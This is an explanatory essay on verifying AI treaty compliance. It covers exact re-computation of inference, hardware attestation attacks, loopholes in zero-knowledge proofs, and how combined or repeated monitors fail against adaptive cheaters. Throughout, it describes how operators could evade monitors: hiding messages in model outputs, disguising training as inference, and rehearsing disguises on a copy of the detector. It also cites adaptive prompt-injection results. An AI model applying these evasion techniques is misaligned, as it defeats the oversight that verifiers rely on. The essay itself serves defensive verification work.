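Proof-of-learning failed largely because the verifier had to tolerate small differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows how a verifier can check inference without this tolerance.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. AI chips split long sums into many parts, and the order in which they add these parts varies with the chip, the software and the number of requests in a batch.

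Verifiers have usually treated the resulting differences as random noise and accepted approximate matches. A cheater could use this tolerance to hide messages in a model's output, modify the software, or secretly add undeclared requests to a batch.

Cankaya found that the order is hardly ever random. The verifier can reproduce every bit of the result if the operator records five things:

- the type of chip
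- the exact model
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together at each step

The exception is software that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. Among the models Cankaya tested, only some of those that store their parameters as compressed integers used such software.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how four types of NVIDIA chip round. In one test on part of a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. With exact matching, the verifier needs no threshold, so a forger has no margin to exploit.

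This puts little burden on the operator. Inference runs at full speed, whereas an earlier method that made results independent of batch size slowed it by about 20%. The operator must log one extra number per step and keep the inputs, the outputs and a short fingerprint of each calculation. The log must be accurate. Two versions of NVIDIA's software produced internal values that differed by 1% to 5%, so an honest operator who recorded the wrong version would set off a false alarm.

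The verifier's cost depends on how small a violation it wants to catch. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. Cankaya estimates that, for a large model, these checks take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that a service handling 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) does each day. An operator who passed off training as inference in half of its records would have a 97% chance of failing at least one of the first five checks. But if only one record in a million is false, 3,200 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding a false one, and the verifier would need about 3 million checks for a 95% chance.

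The method exposes false records but not missing ones. However, an undeclared request usually changes the rounding of the other requests in its batch, which would reveal it. But in some of Cankaya's tests, the first stage of inference gave the same result for any batch size once the text was longer than about 4,000 tokens, so an extra request would have left no trace there. A treaty could require software whose rounding always depends on the batch size.

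Cankaya tested only inference, and only on NVIDIA chips. Training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order more often than inference software does. Alternatives with a fixed order exist, and developers of leading models already tend to prefer them because they make training easier to reproduce. Re-running training exactly may therefore be feasible, but this still needs to be demonstrated.

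### When the assumptions fail

A sceptic could object that proofs only move the weakness elsewhere. An operator could evade the energy limit by bringing in electricity that bypasses the meter, and could forge signed records if they have the signing key.

Attestation is an example. A chip with this feature signs a report about the software it is running, so that someone far away can trust the result. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recovered the key that an Intel processor uses to sign these reports. Intel's threat model excluded such physical attacks, but a treaty verifier has to account for them because the servers are in the operator's building.

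One answer is to avoid hardware that both sides have to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which concludes that no single technique can rule out sabotage during a chip's design or manufacture. The paper proposes a gateway for all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The gateway sends the verifier only fingerprints of the data, and a passive optical splitter lets the operator see exactly what the verifier receives. Where the gateway needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together.

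This removes one assumption but leaves others. Someone still has to make sure that no hidden cable or transmitter bypasses the gateway. And the design is meant to keep the results of hidden work inside the building, not to prevent the work.

A correct proof can also establish the wrong thing. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studied zero-knowledge proofs that a secret AI model meets some standard, such as a minimum accuracy. Without breaking the cryptography, a developer who knew the test data in advance could design training data that produced a model tailored to that test. One such model passed with over 99% accuracy but got less than 30% right on new data of the same kind. Six of nine published schemes were at least partly open to this attack. The remedy is to make the developer commit to a model first and then test it on fresh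 data.

Computing work has a similar problem. Kimpson and colleagues mention an attack in which a "hollow" language model, whose calculations are trivial, passes a zero-knowledge proof of inference. An operator might use one to claim credit for work that its chips never did.

The objection is partly right, because a cheater who cannot get around the proof will attack the meter instead, as with the sealed box on the invented power monitor. But the proof still makes the testers' job much smaller, because they can concentrate on the meter, its seals and the cables around it instead of having to imagine every possible disguise for a training run.

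Some assumptions are much safer than others. Random checks require little more than an unpredictable draw, which the two sides can produce together. The 0.059 figure depends on a trustworthy meter, a known clock speed, similar hardware on both sides, and a cheater who has found no more efficient way to do useful work. Testers should start with the last assumption, because they can search for more efficient methods on a single chip, without access to the operator's building.

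## Combining layers and repeated observations

A verifier can add layers of detection or observe for longer, so that a cheater has to escape detection several times. This helps less if the layers or observations tend to miss the same violations.

The usual way to combine layers is to multiply their miss rates. If one layer misses 10% of violations and another misses 20%, then 2% should escape both. When the verifier investigates every alarm from any layer, the formula is

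combined detection probability = 1 − (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × …,

where *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the detection probabilities of the layers. This assumes that the layers are independent, meaning that a violation that has escaped one is no more likely than any other to escape the next. Layers with no common sensors, software or power supply are unlikely to break down for the same reason. But they can still have trouble with the same disguise, and a cheater who knows this will use it.

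### Choosing a second layer

Call the detector from the four-strategy example layer A, and suppose the verifier can afford either layer B or layer C as well. The last two columns apply the formula to each strategy separately:

| Strategy | Share of the test | A | B | C | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| X | 30% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
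| Y | 15% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.980 | 0.950 |
| Z | 5% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.440 | 0.930 |
| Static rate | | 0.925 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.967 | 0.977 |
| Worst case | | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

An informed cheater uses Z, which A with C catches 93% of the time and A with B only 44%. The order is reversed in static tests, where B catches 85% of violations and C barely half. With those static rates, the usual formula gives 98.9% for A with B and 96.4% for A with C.

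The formula is wrong even if nobody adapts. In a static test of both layers together, A with B would catch 96.7% of violations, so about three times as many would escape as the formula predicts. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the correct version for two programs that look for attacks on a computer network:

chance that both miss = *Q*(A) × *Q*(B) + covariance.

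Here *Q* is the average miss rate of each program, and the covariance is positive if the two programs tend to miss the same attacks. For A with B, the product is 1.1% and the covariance adds 2.2 percentage points. For A with C, the product is 3.6% and the covariance subtracts 1.25 points, because C does well on the attacks that A often misses.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the two best programs do not necessarily make the best pair. Each layer should be strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. They also want testers to report results by type of attack, because attackers control how often each type occurs.

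Engineers had already met this problem with accidental failures. Some safety systems run several separately written programs for the same task, in the hope that they will not all fail at once. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together more often than independence would allow. Eckhardt and Lee explain this with a model in which some cases are hard for everyone, so even programs written by teams that never communicate tend to fail on the same ones.

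Redundancy still helped in that experiment. Groups of three programs, which succeeded when at least two answered correctly, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups did worse than some single programs. But no opponent was picking out hard test cases.

### Independence within a strategy

The 44% and 93% figures still assume that, among violations that use the same strategy, escaping one layer does not make escaping the other more likely. Suppose half of the test runs with Z train a large model and half train a small one. Layer A catches 60% of the large ones and layer B catches 40%, but neither ever catches a small one. Their average rates for Z are still 30% and 20%, but a cheater who trains a small model always escapes. Littlewood and Strigini recommend narrower categories for this reason, including separate ones for conditions such as heavy network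 traffic.

The verifier can work out a range for the detection probability without assuming independence. If B misses every run with Z that A misses, B adds nothing and the probability stays at 30%. If their misses overlap as little as possible, the probability is 50%. Layer C alone catches 90% of runs with Z, and A alone catches at least 90% of runs with each of the other strategies. A and C together therefore catch at least 90% of runs whichever strategy the adversary uses, however much their misses overlap.

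If testers know only each layer's worst-case detection rate, and not which strategy produced it, they can put those rates into the usual formula, which gives 44% for A with B and 65% for A with C. The true worst case cannot be lower than this result as long as the layers are independent within each strategy. It can be much higher when no single strategy is best against both layers, as with A and C.

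More layers also mean more false alarms. If A and C each raise a false alarm in 1% of honest cases, a verifier who acts on either one will investigate up to 2% of honest cases. Keeping the total at 1% requires stricter thresholds, which lower the detection rates in the table. Acting only when both layers raise an alarm would reduce false alarms but catch 27% of runs with Z.

### Do real monitors have the same weak spots?

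Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier and Gargiulo's power-cable probe have no sensor in common, yet both had the most trouble with lightweight fine-tuning mixed with inference. The cause is that each fine-tuning update is short, regardless of which instrument measures it.

The telemetry classifier caught about 92% of runs and the probe about 87% to 97%, averaged over all the disguises each team held out. The usual formula would combine these rates into a detection probability of about 99% or more. For lightweight fine-tuning, the classifier caught 43% of runs and the probe 48% to 88%, so the formula gives only 70% to 93%, and that still assumes the two are independent within that strategy. If the classifier caught only runs that the probe also caught, the combined probability could be as low as 48%.

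These calculations are rough because the two teams used different models and versions of the disguise, and Rahman and Tajdari's evaders had studied an earlier classifier. To measure the overlap, a verifier would need recordings of the same hidden runs from both instruments, and nobody has made these. Gargiulo's extra rule for the dip in power during an update is closer to layer C. It would add little as a general detector of training, but it targets the case where the main classifier fails.

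A meter on the building's supply may also complement a monitor on the chip. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the only disguise that hid most of the five-minute windows varied the amount of work in each step. Kimpson and colleagues point out that none of Gargiulo's four disguises does this. Rahman and Tajdari tested a related disguise, in which the chip processes several batches of data before each update, and their classifier caught every run even without training on that disguise. However, the building meter's tests did not include lightweight fine-tuning, so the meter may be no better than the other two at detecting it.

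Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent, but some of them share obvious weaknesses. A small, loyal team could defeat both a whistleblower programme and staff interviews. Either one pairs better with a power meter, because staff loyalty does not reduce the electricity that training needs. But a cheater can combine a loyal team with a good disguise, since neither interferes with the other, so the formula should use each layer's worst-case detection rate. If the meter catches the best disguise 30% of the time and whistleblowers expose the most loyal team 20% of the time, the combined rate is 44%, the same as for A with B.

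### Experiments with combined detectors

In an early machine-learning test of combined weak defences, He, Wei and colleagues (*Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2017) attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how they worked. They used a small sample of at most 100 pictures from each collection, but altered every picture so that it defeated each combined defence.

One of the three defences combines detectors by Gong, Metzen and Feinman, each with colleagues, that were not designed to work together. It raises an alarm if any of its detectors does. To get past it, He and colleagues had to change colour photographs by an average of 0.18, about 60% more than the 0.11 needed without a detector, but people still could not see the changes.

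They also made pictures to fool one detector and then tried them on the other two:

| Detector the attacker targeted | Also fooled Gong's | Also fooled Metzen's | Also fooled Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's | 21% | 18% | – |

An attacker who targeted only Metzen's detector would therefore have got past all three between 43% and 51% of the time. An attacker who targeted only Feinman's would have succeeded at most 18% of the time. Feinman's detector added almost no protection to either of the others, whereas Gong's and Metzen's each stopped about half of the pictures made to fool the other.

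The components of the other two combinations were designed to work together. The first combination compares the classifier's answers for the original picture, a version with fewer colours and a blurred version. Its developers had reported that it was 99.74% accurate on an equal mix of ordinary pictures and pictures altered without knowledge of the defence. On handwritten digits, an attacker needed a change only 23% larger to defeat the combination than to defeat the reduced colours alone. The second combination adds classifiers that each specialise in telling a few digits apart. It raised the necessary change by 81% over an undefended classifier, the largest increase He and colleagues found for a combination not built around reduced colours.

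Warren He and colleagues concluded that combining weak defences is not enough to make a strong one. *ATHENA* (2020) also describes two or three weak defences as unlikely to work against every kind of attacker, but proposes combining many different ones. Each defence changes the picture in its own way, such as by rotating it, then passes it to a classifier trained on pictures with the same change. The classifiers then vote. More variety makes it more likely, but not certain, that some defence covers each weak spot, so tests should still include an attacker who knows the whole set.

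### The cost of evading several layers

Each disguise also burdens the cheater, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that these burdens add up because an operator must evade monitors on the chip, in the cluster and at the building's supply at the same time. They therefore regard their detection rates as a lower bound for a system with more layers. This is correct for the disguises they tested if the alarm thresholds stay the same, because another layer can only add detections, but their rates aren't a lower bound for disguises they didn't test.

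How much more effort an attacker needs depends on whether each layer must be evaded in a different way. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a service that runs on several computers, any one of which can keep it going. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each computer needs several times the effort, but hardly any extra if the computers share a flaw and the attacker finds it.

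In the invented power-monitor example, an undisguised run takes 29 days and the operator has to finish within 90. If hiding from the power monitor doubles the time and hiding from a second layer doubles it again, the run would take 116 days, so the operator could not use both disguises. But if one disguise works against both layers, the run takes 58 days and the second layer does not help the verifier.

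A disguise that fools one sensor can also make the evader easier to detect with another. Rahman and Tajdari measured extra power draw at the wall socket during several of their disguises, which is good evidence that a second sensor can make evasion harder. But they did not build a detector from the wall readings or design the disguises to fool both sensors. An evader who knew about the wall meter might find a way to mislead the telemetry without drawing so much extra power.

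An extra layer can therefore raise the worst-case detection probability by making the least-detected strategy too slow or expensive to use, even if it doesn't catch that strategy more often. To claim this benefit, testers need to build the combined disguise and measure how much time and money it takes. Adding up the time and money for separate disguises would overstate the benefit whenever one trick works against both layers.

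### Watching for longer

The same mistake can occur when a single monitor makes repeated observations. Against the hardest disguise in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracking program flagged 27% of five-minute windows. A day has 288 of them. If they were independent, the chance that a hidden run would escape all day without a single alarm would be

0.73²⁸⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰,

which is zero for all practical purposes. Yet 13% of the runs escaped detection over a full day.

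One reason is that a single alarm is not enough to accuse anyone. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, an honest data centre would have at least one alarm on

1 − 0.99²⁸⁸ ≈ 94%

of days, if its false alarms were independent. The verifier needs a rule for the whole day that honest operators rarely break. It could, for example, require at least ten alarms. An honest day would have about three on average and would reach ten less than 0.1% of the time. A run with 27% of its windows flagged would have about 78 alarms and would almost certainly be caught.

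The other reason is that 27% is an average over very different runs. Every window of a run has the same basic rhythm and background work. When the training steps repeated between about 0.9 and 1.3 times a second, the program flagged only 1% to 7% of windows. In 15 of the 200 runs it flagged 2% or fewer, close to the rate for honest work. Under the ten-alarm rule, a run with 2% of its windows flagged would average about six alarms a day and be caught on only about 7% of days.

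Kimpson and colleagues used a more flexible rule, which lets the verifier stop at any time instead of fixing the length of the observation in advance. They compared each window's score with the scores of 5,000 honest windows. If a share *p* of those scored at least as high, the window received the value

*e* = 1 / (2√*p*).

A window with a score in the top 1% gets a value of 5, one in the top quarter gets 1, and the most ordinary window gets 0.5. The program multiplies these values as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. The average value for an honest window is 1, and if honest windows are independent, the chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. In the simulation, the product exceeded 1,000 on 3 of 2,000 honest days, which is consistent with that limit.

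For honest work, the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window, because many small values outweigh a few large ones. Hidden training is detected only if its windows score high often enough to overcome this shrinkage. With the less effective disguise, even the runs that were hardest to detect had several times as many flagged windows as honest work, so the evidence built up. With the more effective disguise, some runs looked so ordinary that the product did not tend to grow.

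A more sensitive test might catch some of these runs. Over 30 days, honest work should produce about 86 alarms, while a run with 2% of its windows flagged should produce about 173, a difference far too large to be chance. But this works only if the verifier knows that this data centre's honest rate is 1%. Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms in practice could be correlated, for example because the same background work continues for weeks. An honest site with a steady rate of 2% would look the same as the hidden run, and observing it for longer would make the verifier more confident in a false accusation.

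Longer observation helps most when something changes. If nothing does, another month of readings from the same meter may add little to the first day's. A new model size or a different set of chips could shift the training rhythm to one the program detects easily. The verifier can also change how it observes, such as by adding a second meter closer to the chips.

### Repeated looks and repeated tries

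Cheaters can also benefit from repetition, often more than the verifier does. An operator with a copy of the detector can test many disguises before starting the real run. If each new disguise has a 2% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the operator has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works in 100 attempts. The operator can then use that disguise in the real run, so the verifier never sees the ones that failed.

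These attempts are not fully independent either, since a hundred versions of a bad idea may all fail. But the operator can drop that idea and try another, whereas the verifier observes the same disguise each time, the one the operator finally chose. The operator can also learn from failures, as the adaptive attackers of language models did.

The advantage shifts to the defender if the operator has to practise on the live monitor. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of detection, the chance of at least one detection in ten attempts is 97%. This is a good reason to keep copies of the detector away from operators where possible, and to treat a series of odd but harmless alarms as a possible rehearsal.

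The verifier can also create independent observations instead of hoping for them. Suppose that each week it draws a few of the operator's records at random and re-runs the work, and that each draw has a 5% chance of exposing a continuing violation. After a year, the chance of detection is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

Unlike the power readings from a training run, these draws do not depend on the operator's choices. The operator cannot make this week's draw resemble last week's, and practising on a copy of the procedure doesn't help predict the next draw.

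## Which detection probability to report

A verifier that has tested a monitor thoroughly will have several detection rates. The hypothetical power monitor caught 95% of the training runs its makers staged, but only 41% of the runs that used the best disguise testers found. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty will probably want a single number, which could be the lowest rate or an average over the cheaters it expects. It could instead ask for a separate rate for each kind of cheater.

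### The lowest rate

A state with a lot to gain from cheating will look for the monitor's weakest point, so the detection rate at that point matters most. Nuclear inspectors already calculate the detection probability for many ways of diverting a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for a bomb, and usually report the lowest (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*).

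Their example uses invented but realistic figures for a uranium enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders of depleted, enriched and natural uranium. The cheater does best by taking four-fifths of the significant quantity from one enriched cylinder, nearly emptying it, and the rest from the depleted stock. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8% chance of picking that one. With the depleted stock included, the detection probability is 11.2%. Taking the whole amount from two enriched cylinders would raise it to about 17%.

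Baker and colleagues reason similarly about AI treaties. A cheater will get around whichever of their four checks has the lowest detection probability, so the whole regime is only as good as that check. They add that this rule of thumb ignores small violations spread across several places, such as some hidden work in declared data centres and some in secret ones. This omission matters because, at the enrichment plant, splitting the theft made it harder to detect than taking everything from one stock.

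Some computer security researchers also favour reporting the lowest rate. *Trinetra.Q* (2026), which describes software for detecting tampering with quantum computers, calls a detection claim "meaningful only against an attacker who knows the detector". Nasr and colleagues likewise consider fixed sets of attacks insufficient for judging machine-learning defences.

But nuclear inspectors have an advantage over testers of AI monitors, because the cheater in their model only decides how many containers to tamper with and how much to take from each. Bevill's team checked 810,000 combinations for the enrichment plant in 15 seconds. Nobody can list all the ways to disguise a training run, so testers of an AI monitor can report only the lowest detection rate they have found.

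### An expected rate

Few cheaters have full knowledge and unlimited resources, and preparing for such cheaters everywhere is expensive. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews reported attacks on machine-learning systems and examines who would carry them out in practice. Some of these attacks would not achieve anything a real attacker wants, and ordinary security measures can make others less likely.

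Nuclear safeguards experts have had a similar debate. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, says the IAEA's goals for timely detection are clear, but they also cover hundreds of very low-risk facilities and the agency cannot afford to meet them everywhere. *Detection probabilities in fuel cycle oriented safeguards*, a 1987 conference paper, argues against setting one minimum detection probability for every country's nuclear industry.

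A worst-case detection probability near zero also gives a buyer little guidance. If every monitor fails against an intelligence service with a stolen copy of it, the buyer can't tell from the worst case which monitor is best at stopping other attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes progress on the worst-case robustness of general-purpose AI as slow.

An expected detection rate weights the detection probability for each kind of cheater by how common that kind is. In the four-strategy example, a cheater who picks a strategy at random faces a 78% chance of detection, and an informed cheater, who knows the detector, faces 30%. The expected rate is 73% if one cheater in ten is informed and 49% if six in ten are. The verifier cannot learn the share of informed cheaters by testing the detector.

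An expected detection rate can also be too high because it includes people who would never cheat. Suppose that cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 50%, and that everyone knows their own chance. If some people face a 78% chance and others face 30%, only the second group will cheat. The verifier will then catch 30% of actual violations, however rare informed cheaters are. This is a strong reason not to rely on an expected rate in a treaty between governments.

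### A rate for each level of knowledge and effort

The verifier can report a separate detection rate for each kind of cheater, which avoids guessing how common each kind is. Security laboratories already grade attacks in a similar way. Under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products, the grade depends on the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the target that an attack requires. A presentation published by NIST, the US standards agency, applies these factors to tests with fake biometric features made of materials such as latex and silicone. It also records how much of the system the testers could access. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the standard for such tests, recommends repeated testing to find which fakes work.

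A grade still needs an accompanying detection rate. The research organisation RAND defines levels of security against AI model theft according to which attackers each level should withstand. At one level, the system should "likely" stop a single skilled person with several weeks and up to $10,000. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that "likely" should be stated as a probability.

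Reporting detection probability for different levels of attacker skill can show how much skill an attack requires, which the worst case alone does not. *Trinetra.Q* inserts secret test jobs among a quantum computer's real ones. An attacker who can recognise every test job escapes detection by leaving them alone. But detection remained very reliable against a simulated attacker who recognised them 90% of the time, and failed only as that figure approached 99%.

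The cost of evasion is another useful measure. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of finding a reliable way around the safeguards of leading AI models, and their estimates differed by more than a factor of 100. Accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) found that more accurate detectors of fraudulent websites did not have a higher median cost of evasion.

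Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) show in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that a single success rate can leave out a lot. They tried 36 settings of one attack on a language model. The best setting succeeded in 81% of cases and the average setting in 16%, but in every case at least one setting worked. They want researchers to publish all of these figures.

When a verifier reports several detection rates, officials can pick whichever one suits them. The verifier should therefore say what level of cheater it considers realistic and why. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that tests of a spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model should look very different from tests of a self-driving car's worst-case robustness. For a treaty between governments, the verifier's main figure should be the lowest rate found by testers with a copy of the monitor, because a government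 may well obtain a copy or build a good substitute. The verifier should report the other rates alongside that figure.

### What deters a cheater

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the official aims of nuclear safeguards, which include deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". Deterrence depends on the risk that cheaters believe they face, which may differ from the actual risk.

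Suppose that an undetected violation is worth $3 billion to a cheater and that getting caught costs $2 billion, both compared with obeying the rule. At a detection probability of 0.925, the expected result is

0.075 × $3 billion − 0.925 × $2 billion ≈ −$1.6 billion,

and at 0.30 it is

0.70 × $3 billion − 0.30 × $2 billion = +$1.5 billion.

The cheater breaks even at a detection probability of 60%.

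Now suppose the cheater has a disguise but doesn't know which of the two probabilities applies to it. If both seem equally likely, the expected result is a loss of about $60 million, so a cheater who cares only about the average outcome will obey the rule. This is true even if the disguise would in fact have escaped detection 70% of the time. How sure the cheater has to be depends on the penalty:

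| Penalty | Break-even detection probability | Expected result at 0.925 | Expected result at 0.30 | Cheating pays if the cheater is at least this sure that 0.30 applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 86% | −$0.24 billion | +$1.95 billion | 11% |
| $2 billion | 60% | −$1.63 billion | +$1.50 billion | 52% |
| $6 billion | 33% | −$5.33 billion | +$0.30 billion | 95% |

With a heavy penalty, even a little doubt deters the cheater, but the cheater has good reason to remove it. If the penalty is $2 billion and the two detection probabilities are equally likely, a cheater who could find out which one applies would go ahead only if it was 0.30, where the expected gain is $1.5 billion. The chance of that is one half, so the cheater should be willing to pay up to $750 million for a reliable copy of the detector. Building a substitute would probably cost far less.

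Doubt also does not deter a cheater who wrongly believes that a disguise works. That cheater will break the rule and probably get caught, but the forbidden model may already exist by then.

The penalty matters only if other governments impose it. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness* lists detection, its timeliness, and the response to a violation as factors in whether an agreement can work. If governments punish only half of the violations they detect, and the cheater otherwise keeps the gain, a detection probability of 92.5% deters no better than 46% with certain punishment. Cheating would then pay in the example with a $2 billion penalty.

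*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. If one secretly continues and the other finds out in time, both return to an open race. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The Belfer Center at Harvard treats deterrence and assurance to other countries as separate purposes of nuclear safeguards. This example shows why, since a detection probability of 32% might deter a rational rival but would not reassure anyone who feared an irrational one.

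Gan's model also shows why a detection probability needs a deadline. At the start of the pause, the country that complies has 12 months to discover the secret programme before the other country catches up. Two years later it has less than six months, because computing power has kept growing and a secret programme would progress faster. The same monitoring has a 32% chance of discovering the programme in time at the start of the pause, but only a 17% chance two years later.

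It is safer for a verifier to tell governments the lowest detection rate found, and keep secret the disguise that produced it, than to publish only the static rate to deter cheating. The governments that might cheat also rely on the monitor to watch the others, so publishing only the static rate would mislead them about their own security. If they found out, they would have little reason to trust the verifier's other figures. Reporting the lowest rate does still reveal that there is a weakness to look for.

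### What static results are good for

A static test can show that a detector is not good enough. If violations within an adversary's means get past the detector without being tailored to it, an adaptive adversary can use the same ones or find something better. Timm and colleagues use static tests this way in their minimum standard for AI safeguards, which leaves out attacks that adapt to the model. They say that passing does not guarantee security, but that a model that fails lacks protections other developers already use.

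Static tests also give a fair estimate for careless or unsophisticated violations, as long as the test cases resemble the real ones. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) limit their claims in *Beyond AUROC* to attackers of this kind, who submit published attacks on language models without adapting them to the detector. They tested four detectors that look for signs of an attack inside the model. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, none caught more than 42% of attacks on average across twelve attack families. A buyer who sees results this low can reject the detectors without paying for an adaptive evaluation.

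*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares 11 detectors of sabotage at industrial plants and states that their detection rates do not measure performance against an adversary who responds to the detector.

A verifier with many candidates can use static tests to choose which ones to put through expensive testing. Blakely found that detectors that did well on a simulated chemical plant also tended to do well on data from a real facility, although the rates differed between the two. Timm and colleagues compared random combinations of known attacks with combinations chosen by experts. The experts succeeded far more often, but mostly against the same models and in the same subject areas as the random combinations. Experts can therefore use static test results to decide where to start.

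Static tests are much less reliable for choosing the best defence. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

### Why a fixed discount does not work

Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points from the static rate does not reliably give the adaptive rate, because the gap varies too much. In the same paper, the average gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was 20 percentage points on one model and 11.5 on another. The spread is far wider elsewhere. Adaptive attacks cut the detection rate of the image detector by Grosse and colleagues from 98.5% to zero, whereas randomly re-running records remains just as effective if the operator cannot predict which records will be chosen.

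The gap also depends on the static test. In the four-strategy example, the right discount would have been 48, 62.5 or 66 points, depending on which violations the testers staged. Developers could get around any fixed discount by adding easy violations to their test until the discounted rate looked good.

### A model entry

Whoever reports on a layer of verification should give enough detail for readers to judge each rate. An entry for the telemetry classifier by Rahman and Tajdari could look like this:

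| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Classifier after the fifth round of hardening |
| False-alarm rate | 3.06% of thirty-second stretches |
| Static rate | 98.9% of training detected, usually after the classifier had trained on the same disguise |
| Lowest rate found | 43%, for lightweight fine-tuning mixed with inference |
| Testers' knowledge | The makers did the testing and knew the internals of the previous version. Nobody attacked this version with full knowledge |
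| Testers' effort | Five rounds and twenty families of disguises. All recordings, including honest work, took about 117 chip-hours |
| Date | June 2026 |
| Assumptions | The operator cannot forge or replay telemetry or replace the monitoring program. Tests on at most eight chips represent larger systems |
| Proven minimum | None |

With no proven minimum, the worst case could be as low as zero, so the entry says "lowest rate found" instead.

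The false-alarm rate is 3.06% per thirty-second stretch, so each honest chip would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The verifier would need a rule for combining stretches and would then have to measure both rates again.

An entry should also specify the honest work used to measure the false-alarm rate. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless requests. On requests from real users, the detector flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. Small changes in the threshold can also greatly change the detection rate. For one family of attacks, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The detection rate and false-alarm rate in an entry should therefore be measured at the same threshold.

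The effort was modest by a government's standards. At $3 per chip-hour, all the recordings would have cost about $350, not counting the researchers' time. The 43% figure therefore probably overstates the chance of detecting a better-funded cheater.

The date of a detection probability matters because attackers improve. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) describes an attacker and a detector that learned from each other over repeated rounds and never settled into a stable state. The paper warns against certifying a detector because it contains the best current attacker, since the next attacker will train against that detector.

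Each entry is also specific to one rule. If the treaty banned only large new training runs, lightweight fine-tuning would not count as a violation, and the lowest detection rate found would be higher.
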